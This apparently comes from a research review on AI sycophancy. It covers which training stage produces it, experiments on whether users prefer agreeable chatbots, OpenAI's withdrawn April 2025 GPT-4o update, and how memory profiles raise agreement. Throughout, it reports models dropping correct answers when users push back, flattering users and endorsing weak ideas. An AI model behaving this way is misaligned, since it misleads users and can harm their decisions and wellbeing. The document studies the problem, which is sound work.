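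Some of what looks like deference is just the effect of mentioning a letter. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it shifted answers toward B by between half and all of the amount that the professor's statement did. In base models, the professor's statement or the user's own opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention, which makes the suggested answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the model's own. After post-training, this added effect grew to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which makes the suggested answer roughly 7 to 55 times as likely. It stayed about the same in the models built on Llama 3.1. Base training therefore sets which sources influence the model most, and some developers' post-training greatly increases that influence.

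Some of this deference is reasonable, because a professor's statement is evidence that a good assistant would take into account.

To test the second behaviour, the researchers let each model answer and then had the user reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into five equal groups by how firmly it held the answer. The three base models they could measure abandoned at most 20% of their answers in almost every group, and close to none in the firmest. Finished models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

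Sycophancy was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint was the most sycophantic and DPO reduced the rate, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose with every stage.

The contrast with base models is less clear when the user names another answer. Yao and colleagues sent "I think the answer is B" as a reply to the model's answer instead of placing it before the question. Post-trained models switched to the named answer 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came first. OLMo 2 switched from all of its firmest answers at every post-training stage. But the Llama 3.1 base model also switched about half the time, however firm its answer had been. Qwen2.5's finished model switched from only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did. Post-training can therefore reduce switching as well as increase it.

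These results concern the first letter a model writes when answering a multiple-choice question. A model that reasons at length before replying might behave differently.

### Why other studies place the origin elsewhere

Four other studies from 2026 appear to disagree about which training stage sycophancy begins in, but two of them do not measure when models start behaving sycophantically.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompted 17 checkpoints from Olmo 3's base training to write as a sycophantic character and as the opposite. For each checkpoint, they computed the average difference between the model's internal activations in the two cases. This difference is a direction in the model's activation space, and adding it to the activations made the model's writing more sycophantic. A direction that had this effect appeared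 within the first 0.22% of base training, and directions from early checkpoints also had it on the finished assistant. A base model can therefore represent a sycophantic character very early in training. But the researchers prompted the model to write as that character, and a model trained on millions of conversations should be able to write many characters it does not normally adopt, so the result doesn't establish how the model behaves by default.

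The second study is *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026). Yao and colleagues cite it as evidence that small base models abandon about half their answers when challenged. The study reports rates of 40.7% for Gemma 3 and 51.7% for Llama 3.2 under the label "Base", which it uses for models whose activations the researchers had not altered. The sample replies contain phrases such as "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", which is how a chat assistant writes. Genadi and colleagues did not compare training stages, so their results don't show whether base models are sycophantic.

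In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added seven kinds of misleading cue to multiple-choice questions and compared the base and finished models of five families. The Llama 3.1 base model followed the cue to a wrong answer 11 times, and the finished model about 5,950 times. The pattern was similar in three other families. In OLMo 2, the share of correct answers that a cue overturned rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Qwen2.5 was the exception, with the base model following misleading cues more often than the finished one. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers used earlier assistant models to filter and write some of its base training data.

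Different definitions explain some of this. Only one of the seven cues was a user's suggested answer. The others included irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier reply from the model. When Gupta and colleagues looked inside the base models, only the suggested answer left a clear trace, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models respond to claims.

But the difference in firmness cannot explain the rest. Firmer models should flip less often. Yao and colleagues found that they did after a single suggestion, but Gupta and colleagues found that finished models flipped far more than base models. Both teams tested base versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but with different prompts. This may explain the conflicting results, since base models are known to be very sensitive to prompts, but nobody has yet run both sets of prompts side by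 side.

The fourth study provides the strongest evidence that sycophancy comes from preference optimisation. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model could answer, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Olmo 3 7B gave up a correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

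Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy rose only 3.3 points between what appear to be the same two checkpoints. Their rebuttals always named a wrong answer, so the SFT model was already giving way 60.5% of the time and had less room to get worse. They also placed half of the rebuttals before the question, so their result combines deference to a claim with giving way in conversation. Blank and colleagues also tested some challenges that named a wrong answer. Every model gave way more often, but the order of the models stayed mostly the same. Naming an answer therefore explains the higher rates better than the smaller rise.

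The studies agree more closely when grouped by model. On factual questions, Yang et al., Yao et al. and Blank et al. all found that DPO made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give way and the Olmo models more likely to. The effect of preference optimisation seems to depend on the data developers use for it.

Blank and colleagues tested this directly. In half of this Olmo 3 model's preference pairs, as in Think's, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give up a correct answer when challenged. After training on these pairs alone, the SFT checkpoint gave up correct answers 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained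 about three-quarters of the variation in the student's rate.

The pairs contained almost no sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact in conversation. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. The route that Shapira and colleagues describe, in which the data rewards agreement, therefore does not explain why Olmo 3 learned to give way. The model seems to have picked up a general difference between the two teachers, spread thinly over the whole dataset. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples made no difference. Training on the chosen answers alone, without the rejected ones for contrast, produced less than half of the increase.

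### From training stage to responsibility

Yang and colleagues argue that if sycophancy comes mainly from base training and SFT, developers' decisions about training data may be more responsible for it than human preferences. But the three lineages hardly test human preferences. According to Blank and colleagues, a GPT model judged all of Tülu 3's preference pairs. SmolLM3's developers built their preference data from Tülu 3's, and Olmo 3's came from the rule about model size, a GPT judge and a small set of synthetic conversations. People seem to have compared few, if any, of the answers. Yang and colleagues' finding that preference optimisation added little sycophancy is therefore about developers' substitutes for human raters. Sharma and colleagues' claim was about people, and a company that trains its models on its own users' ratings could get a very different result.

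Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences could also have entered earlier, through SFT examples written by preference-trained models. As a first check, they scored a public collection of human preferences along their sycophancy direction, and it scored lower than the SFT and preference data of all three families. But the models that wrote the examples were not trained on that collection, so the check can't rule out that human preferences entered this way.

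A rise in sycophancy during preference optimisation doesn't necessarily come from raters' preferences either. In Olmo 3, most of the rise came from the developers' decision to treat a larger model's answers as better, which no user or rater had asked for. The developers presumably didn't intend to increase sycophancy, since the preference pairs looked harmless and were meant to make the model more capable.

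If base training on almost any large collection of human writing teaches a model to defer to professors, then neither a particular decision by the developer nor the preferences of the product's users caused the deference. The developer still decides whether to leave it in place, since later training can reduce a tendency that began earlier. Qwen2.5's finished model held its firmest answers better than its base model did, and Tülu 3 became more resistant during DPO.

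Wherever sycophancy first appears, developers are therefore responsible for it in at least one sense, because they can measure it after each stage and correct it before release. Comparing checkpoints is not enough to show that they caused it. For Olmo 3's DPO stage, Blank and colleagues provided the missing evidence by showing that changing the training data changed the behaviour. Nobody has done the same for the much larger rise in social sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found at SFT.

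## Testing what users choose when they have a choice

To find out whether users want sycophancy, researchers have to offer people alternatives and record what they choose, because tracing sycophancy to a training stage doesn't show what users want.

A convincing test assigns people to models at random. People who already use a flattering chatbot may have picked it because they like flattery, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of what others want. The models should be unlabelled, since few people would knowingly pick one called "sycophantic", and a familiar brand could attract them for other reasons. The choice should have consequences, such as deciding which model the person talks to next, because nothing depends on an answer to a questionnaire. One option should be the kind of model people already use, because people who prefer a flattering model to a rude one may not want more flattery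 than ChatGPT gives them now.

### Approval against disapproval

When Cheng and colleagues had people discuss conflicts from their own lives with a model, participants gave higher ratings to the model that took their side. The difference in rated quality was 9% in the preprint and 9% to 15% in the journal version, which appeared in *Science* in March 2026 and covers 2,405 people in three experiments. Trust was 6% to 9% higher, and the stated likelihood of using the model again was 13% higher, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations.

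In the live conversations, the comparison model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The experiment therefore compared something like an ordinary assistant with one that condemned everybody. The researchers had deliberately looked for ambiguous disputes, where blanket condemnation can be as wrong as blanket approval, so users had good reason to rate the comparison model lower.

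This objection is weaker for the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people each imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes and read a single reply. Reddit users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, so the disapproving reply matched the human verdict, and participants still rated it lower. However, the lower ratings could reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a desire for praise. A neutral model would have helped separate the two, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked one. They had found that people often read neutral answers as approval.

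### Three styles side by side

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discuss it briefly with each of three versions of GPT-4o, labelled A, B and C. One supported the user's views, one stayed impartial, and one questioned the user and offered counterarguments. The researchers shuffled which style got which letter. Participants then picked the model they would most want to continue talking to.

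People chose the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, well above the one-third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the models made a detectable difference. People who chose the sycophantic model were more likely to say that it had understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging model to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging model more often said that its advice was the most objective.

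This is better evidence of demand than ratings from people who have used only one model. Still, participants were answering a question at the end of a short session, and they had nothing to lose by answering differently. Also, none of the three options was an ordinary assistant. To make the neutral model, the researchers generated a normal answer and then deleted any validating language in a second pass, because language models tend to side with the user even without being told to. Most people preferred warm agreement to an assistant with the warmth removed, but they might not want more agreement than ordinary assistants already give.

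The choices also differed from what people say they want. In a separate survey, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how much they valued different kinds of support, either from an AI or from someone close to them. People valued emotional support and validation much more from friends and family than from an AI, but they valued practical advice about equally from both. A company that relied on the survey would have built an informative adviser, but most people in the choice experiment, which had different participants, preferred the model that made them feel understood.

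### When one option resembles the ordinary model

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the comparison that the other two studies lacked. Its 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger, or how large a taxpayer's bill would be. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed some decisions with a baseline assistant designed to resemble ChatGPT, discussed others with a more sycophantic version, and made the rest without a chat. The two assistants had identical instructions, except that the sycophantic one was told to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

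The researchers measured the slant by counting arguments. For someone deciding how many paid counting tasks to take on, for example, good hourly pay is a reason to do more and boredom is a reason to do fewer. The baseline assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. For the more sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points.

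People did not prefer the more sycophantic version. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They also chose between the same chatbot and a different one for a later conversation, knowing that the researchers would honour one of their choices for a random 1% of participants. About 65% wanted the same chatbot again, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version.

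These differences are tiny, and the last one could be due to chance. But with a standard error of 0.8 points, even a one-point increase in demand would be hard to reconcile with the data. The underlying model mattered more. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the share who wanted the same chatbot by 5.6 points.

### Whether models already sit where users want them

Conlon and Schwardmann checked how typical their baseline was by sending the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The baseline was more sycophantic than 73.5% of them, and the experiment's more sycophantic version exceeded them all. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant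 trend since 2024.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of sycophancy that pleases them most. Companies could easily make their models more sycophantic, but so far they have not, and the participants gave them no reason to.

However, two levels are not enough to locate a peak. If satisfaction rises with sycophancy up to some point and then falls, and people like a slant of 29 points slightly better than one of 59, the peak is somewhere below 59. It could be at 30, 10, or zero. To rule out 10 or zero, the researchers would have needed to test a version less sycophantic than their baseline.

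The similarity of the 102 models doesn't show that demand set their level either, because models that learned from one another's answers could end up equally slanted whatever users wanted. The researchers also accessed these models through APIs, but Klem and Peters found that three of the four consumer apps they tested were more sycophantic overall than the same company's API. Users may also have grown used to today's assistants, so the level they prefer may partly reflect what companies have been giving them.

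### A more accurate model that people liked less

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini, given no special instructions about its manner, with three modified versions. The "objective" version, meant to be less sycophantic than the ordinary model, put accuracy ahead of agreement but was instructed to stay respectful. A mildly sycophantic version avoided direct criticism, and a strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of the facts.

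The researchers first asked each version questions that invite common misconceptions and repeatedly challenged its answers. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on general knowledge questions without pressure, so the instructions had changed how readily the model yielded to challenges but not its general knowledge.

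Next, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Each person talked to only one version of the model. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. But neither sycophantic version scored detectably higher than the ordinary model on any of these measures.

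Approval fell when the model agreed less than usual but didn't rise when it agreed more, as we would expect if users' bliss point were near the current level. But the study had only about 50 people per version, too few to detect differences as small as those Conlon and Schwardmann found.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on one set of questions and approval in discussions of opinion, where there was often no correct answer, so the "accuracy-approval gap" in their title does not mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. Their instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so a model that disagreed just as often but more warmly might have lost no approval.

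### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The studies used the word "sycophantic" for different amounts of agreement and compared it with different alternatives.

| Study | Less sycophantic option | More sycophantic option | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (live conversations) | Condemns the user's actions | Endorses them about as often as commercial models do | The more sycophantic one |
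| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral with validation removed, or challenging | Told to agree and support | The more sycophantic one (54.6% of choices) |
| Naveed and Fain | Told to put accuracy first | Ordinary model | The ordinary model |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary model | Told to agree and validate | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Close to an ordinary model | Told to build the user's confidence | The less sycophantic one, very slightly |

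People preferred more agreement when the alternative was cooler or harsher than an ordinary assistant, but not when it was an ordinary assistant. On this reading, the results don't conflict and suggest that users want about as much agreement as they now get, or at least don't want more.

The subject of the conversation may also be part of the explanation. Cheng's and Ibrahim's participants brought personal troubles, and feeling understood may be much of what people want from such a conversation. Someone estimating a tax bill for a bonus has more use for the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seemed to see chatbots as more useful for finding right answers. When they could choose which tasks to discuss with one, they chose tasks with a correct answer more often and moral ones less often. The missing experiment would let people with a personal dilemma choose between the ordinary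 assistant, a more sycophantic version and a less sycophantic one.

Whether a study measured ratings or choices explains less. Ibrahim and colleagues found a preference for sycophancy in people's choices, and Cheng and colleagues found one in ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann collected both from the same people and found preferences in the same direction.

### Whether users notice

If users can't recognise sycophancy, their choices are weak evidence that they want it. But they do seem to recognise it when researchers ask them directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating for the highly sycophantic chatbots would exceed about 99% of the ratings for the others. People noticed the uncritical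 agreement most, the fawning almost as much and the excitable tone much less.

They may not think about it without such a prompt. Cheng's participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as other participants described the disapproving model that way.

How users react to flattery depends largely on how open it is. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or kept to a balanced view, and either complimented them or kept a neutral tone. When the chatbot moved towards their opinion in a neutral tone, people found it more authentic and trusted it more, but when it also complimented them, the effect was the opposite.

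A company that removed compliments in response to complaints about flattery could therefore end up with a model that agrees with users just as much and that they trust more. The result also complicates Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people rated a more sycophantic version slightly lower. That version flattered people more as well as slanting its arguments, so they may have been reacting to the flattery and might have accepted the same slant in a plainer tone.

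Some users test their chatbots for flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. One user proposed deliberately weak startup ideas, and ChatGPT endorsed them all. Others pretended to be a different person, asked the same question from two angles, or compared the reply with one from Claude or Gemini. Many then wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to stop flattering them.

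Other people on the same forum looked for affirmation, often because they were isolated or dealing with trauma or poor mental health. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they can't show how common either attitude is. The posts do show that some people reject sycophancy after recognising it and others value it.

### Approval now and benefit later

People rate a conversation when it ends, but some of its effects come later. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, except for a control group, which had none. Throughout the study, users of the sycophantic model found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the neutral one, and they increasingly felt that the model understood them.

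Over the same three weeks, users of the sycophantic model reported less satisfaction with their social lives than users of the neutral model, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They did not spend less time with other people. The difference seems to have come from comparing people with the chatbot, because these users felt almost as well understood by it as by the people around them. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. A company that collected only ratings of conversations would have seen that users approved of the model but missed their lower satisfaction with their social lives.

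The effects were small, and the researchers had treated social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They had also chosen topics where the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical support could do harm. The comparison was again with a neutral model whose validating language had been removed, so the study can't show how much of this negative effect ordinary assistants already have.

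In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), participants tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers, which was that the numbers were even. Of those using an ordinary GPT model, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who instead saw random sequences that fitted it. The ordinary model behaved much like one instructed to confirm the user's guess, and people who see only examples that fit a wrong idea have no reason to abandon it.

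In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, the baseline assistant helped even though it favoured the user's side. Participants who chatted with it made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer than those who had no chat. Across all tasks, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% expected the assistant to push them further apart. The assistant still supplied facts and some opposing arguments, and participants may have learned to discount its slant. With a more sycophantic version, the two groups ended up about as far apart as they did without a chatbot.

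The measured harm of sycophancy also depends on what it is compared with. Cheng's participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,099 people but compared the sycophantic model with a neutral one. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than users of the neutral one. The two studies measured different outcomes, but some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the disapproving model making people more apologetic.

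Approval is therefore a better guide to benefit in some settings than in others. In the economic tasks, the more sycophantic assistant was less informative and people rated it less useful, so a company following the ratings would have made the right decision. In personal conversations, people approved of the version that left them less satisfied with their friends, possibly because they can often tell within minutes whether a chatbot has helped with a calculation, whereas a change in a friendship takes longer to appear and has many other possible causes. Sun and Wang recount that OpenAI gave a related explanation for the GPT-4o update it withdrew, saying it had optimised for short-term satisfaction.

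### One default for divided tastes

Even if the 54.6% in Ibrahim's experiment wanted exactly what they chose, the other 45.4% wanted something else. How many of those people get it depends on how companies turn preferences into products.

Suppose ten companies each run this experiment on similar users and make the winning style their only default. All ten would release a sycophantic assistant, and nearly half of users would get a style they would not have picked. The assistants would be alike because each company chose to offer only one style, though the majority's preference determined which one.

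The minority that a rival company could try to serve is itself divided. The test statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues report implies that one of the other two models was chosen about 25% of the time and the other about 20%. A company that built its default around either style would start with less than half the sycophantic style's support. It would also have to persuade those users to switch, and they may care more about price or coding ability than about tone.

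Preference optimisation can have the same effect within a single model. Suppose a developer started with a model that used the three styles equally often and trained it on these choices. In the formula for the ideal solution, a larger β means more optimisation pressure, and β = 10 raises the ratios between the styles' shares of the choices to the tenth power. The trained model would be sycophantic more than 99.9% of the time.

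People's tastes also differ in aspects of style other than sycophancy. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, analysed three public collections of people's choices between two answers. They kept only pairs with similar content and tested nine features of style. In one collection, friendlier answers were more likely to be chosen. In another, answers with more figurative language were more likely to be chosen, and friendliness had no significant effect. In the third, people favoured persuasive answers but were less likely to choose authoritative ones. The collections contained different questions and answers as well as different people, so taste may not explain all of the differences between them.

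Chevi and colleagues then let people adjust an answer's style until they liked it, to see whether preferences differed between individuals. More extraverted participants preferred less friendly and less figurative answers, while more neurotic participants liked figurative language and disliked an authoritative tone. The study had only ten participants and 162 usable choices, so these links to personality are hypotheses to test on a larger group.

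Larger studies suggest that it is hard to predict from someone's profile whether they want a model to agree with them. Cheng and colleagues measured personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and none of them significantly changed how much sycophancy raised people's ratings of a model. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects they measured were no stronger in people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Neither study tried to predict who would choose which model, so a better predictor may exist. Until someone finds one, a developer who wants to serve the other 45% will have to ask users which model they prefer.

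## Separating product design from user demand

Companies rarely ask users how agreeable an assistant should be. They infer it from clicks, return visits and the settings people leave unchanged, all of which are affected by the product's design. Apparent user preferences may therefore depend heavily on how the company collected the data.

Researchers can measure the effect of a product design choice by keeping the model's weights fixed and changing only that choice. Klem and Peters compared consumer apps with APIs, which differ in several ways, so they couldn't show which differences mattered. The comparisons below would separate them.

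| Design choice | Comparison that leaves the trained model unchanged |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Send the same questions with different standing instructions. |
| Memory | Send the same question with no memory, with the user's own details, and with a stranger's. |
| Feedback buttons | Show similar users the same answers, but vary at random what the product asks for: a thumb, a choice between two answers, or a verdict a week later. |
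| Presets | Send the same questions under each preset. |
| Default model | Offer everyone the same models, but vary at random which one is already selected. |
| Measure for approving updates | Score the same candidate models by several measures and see whether each measure picks the same winner. |

Feedback buttons and approval measures affect users mainly through the next model the company releases. Comparing different buttons or measures can show that the feedback signal or the winning candidate changes. To see how much the assistant's behaviour changes as a result, the company would have to train or release both versions of the assistant.

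### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost immediately that the model flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Monday OpenAI was withdrawing the update.

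OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company built a sycophantic model update. Engineers test many small changes to post-training separately, then combine the promising ones into one model. Reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. This update combined changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and newer data, among others. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

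An example with invented numbers shows how changing the reward weights can make a model agree with users more often, even if their clicks stay the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 0.3 higher than an agreeing answer, while the thumbs reward scores the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs reward has the rest, the correction scores 0.22 higher overall. If the primary reward's weight falls to 60%, the agreeing answer scores 0.02 higher. If the model initially agrees half the time and the optimisation pressure, β, is 10, the ideal trained model would agree 10% of the time under the first weighting and 55% under the second.

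Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one. Such tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested several candidates this way, and that users preferred the answers of one, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. None of the tests an update had to pass measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only its testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable results, and it released HH.

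Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to curb the flattery quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Only the Sunday change altered the product without changing the trained model. It could have shown how far a system prompt can suppress behavior learned in training, but OpenAI gave no measurements, and the rollback followed within hours.

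### User signals and company decisions

| Part of the episode | What users contributed | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs reward | Clicks on single answers | To train on the clicks, and how heavily to weight them |
| Primary reward | Unclear, since OpenAI has not described its ingredients | To combine changes that weakened its influence |
| Memory | Details from past conversations | What to store and when to show it to the model |
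| A/B test | Preferences and return visits | Which measures to collect, and that a win on them was enough |
| Testers' doubts | Nothing, because the testers were staff | To release the update anyway |
| Rollback | Public complaints | To act on the complaints, and which version to restore |

Users contributed to most of these steps. Of these, the return visits are the strongest evidence of demand, but HH differed from its rivals in several ways, and people may have come back for its better memory or fresher knowledge.

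The two accounts also differ over the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's own account is more cautious, calling its findings an early assessment and allowing that each of the combined changes may have contributed. The company could have settled the cause by training HH again without the thumbs reward, but neither account mentions such a test.

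### Why users rewarded the update and then objected

The people who liked HH in the A/B test may not be the people who complained. The test covered a small number of users, and the complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users". Nobody has published the share of all users who disliked the update, so most may have liked it or not noticed.

The same person could also have done both, because praise that pleases someone once may annoy them by the twentieth time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, acknowledges something similar, that the company did not fully allow for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

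Because optimisation magnifies slight preferences, it can make a model's behaviour more extreme than anything people approved when choosing between its answers. For example, someone who prefers the warmer of two sensible answers has not indicated whether they want to be called a genius.

The rollback is also a poor guide to what users wanted. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people then continued to use a model that the company considered too sycophantic.

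Users' recollections don't establish which version was more flattering. One person in the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied remembered the April release as objective and the versions after May as flattering.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed the older models from ChatGPT. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users called it colder and felt they had lost a friend. VentureBeat described users' dismay at the abrupt removal. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers.

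The protest over GPT-4o's removal is stronger evidence of demand than any thumbs-up, because people were objecting to the loss of something they had been using. It is less clear whether they missed how GPT-4o agreed with them, its warmth, its writing, or simply a manner they were used to. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o at the same time as it introduced GPT-5, so the protest reflects both dislike of GPT-5 and dislike of having no choice.

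OpenAI continued to judge its product partly by return visits. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal gives the company a reason to make the model somewhat warmer again, whether or not the users it gains would endorse the change on reflection.

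OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though programmers could still use it through the API (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). OpenAI said when it announced the retirement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries write, the number would be several times larger.

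The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could pick it. Only paying subscribers could choose a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice, which is still a small minority. But by then OpenAI had adjusted GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to requests for more warmth, so some people who had wanted GPT-4o for its manner may have found the newer models warm enough.

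### Conversation history and memory

Researchers have tested memory more carefully than most other design choices, because they can send a model the same question with and without a user's history.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking whatever they normally would and averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile, a set of details about the student extracted from that history. The table shows the changes in percentage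 points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

The profile had a much larger effect than the full history on three of the models, even though it contains less about the student. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Conversations from a public dataset, which had nothing to do with the student, also raised the rate by 5 to 15 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, Gemini and Llama.

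In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained political issues, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. History alone made no significant difference, but the explanations moved closer to the students' views when the model could accurately guess those views.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a control that Jain and colleagues had lacked, a profile of a different user. They sent 14 models questions written to elicit agreement with a particular fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, while a profile of a different user changed little. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The effect therefore comes from the profile's content rather than its mere presence.

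Placement also mattered, since the profile added only 3.9 points when a long conversation about mathematics and science separated it from the question. The users were fictional and the questions were written to fit them, so the size of the effect could be quite different in ordinary use.

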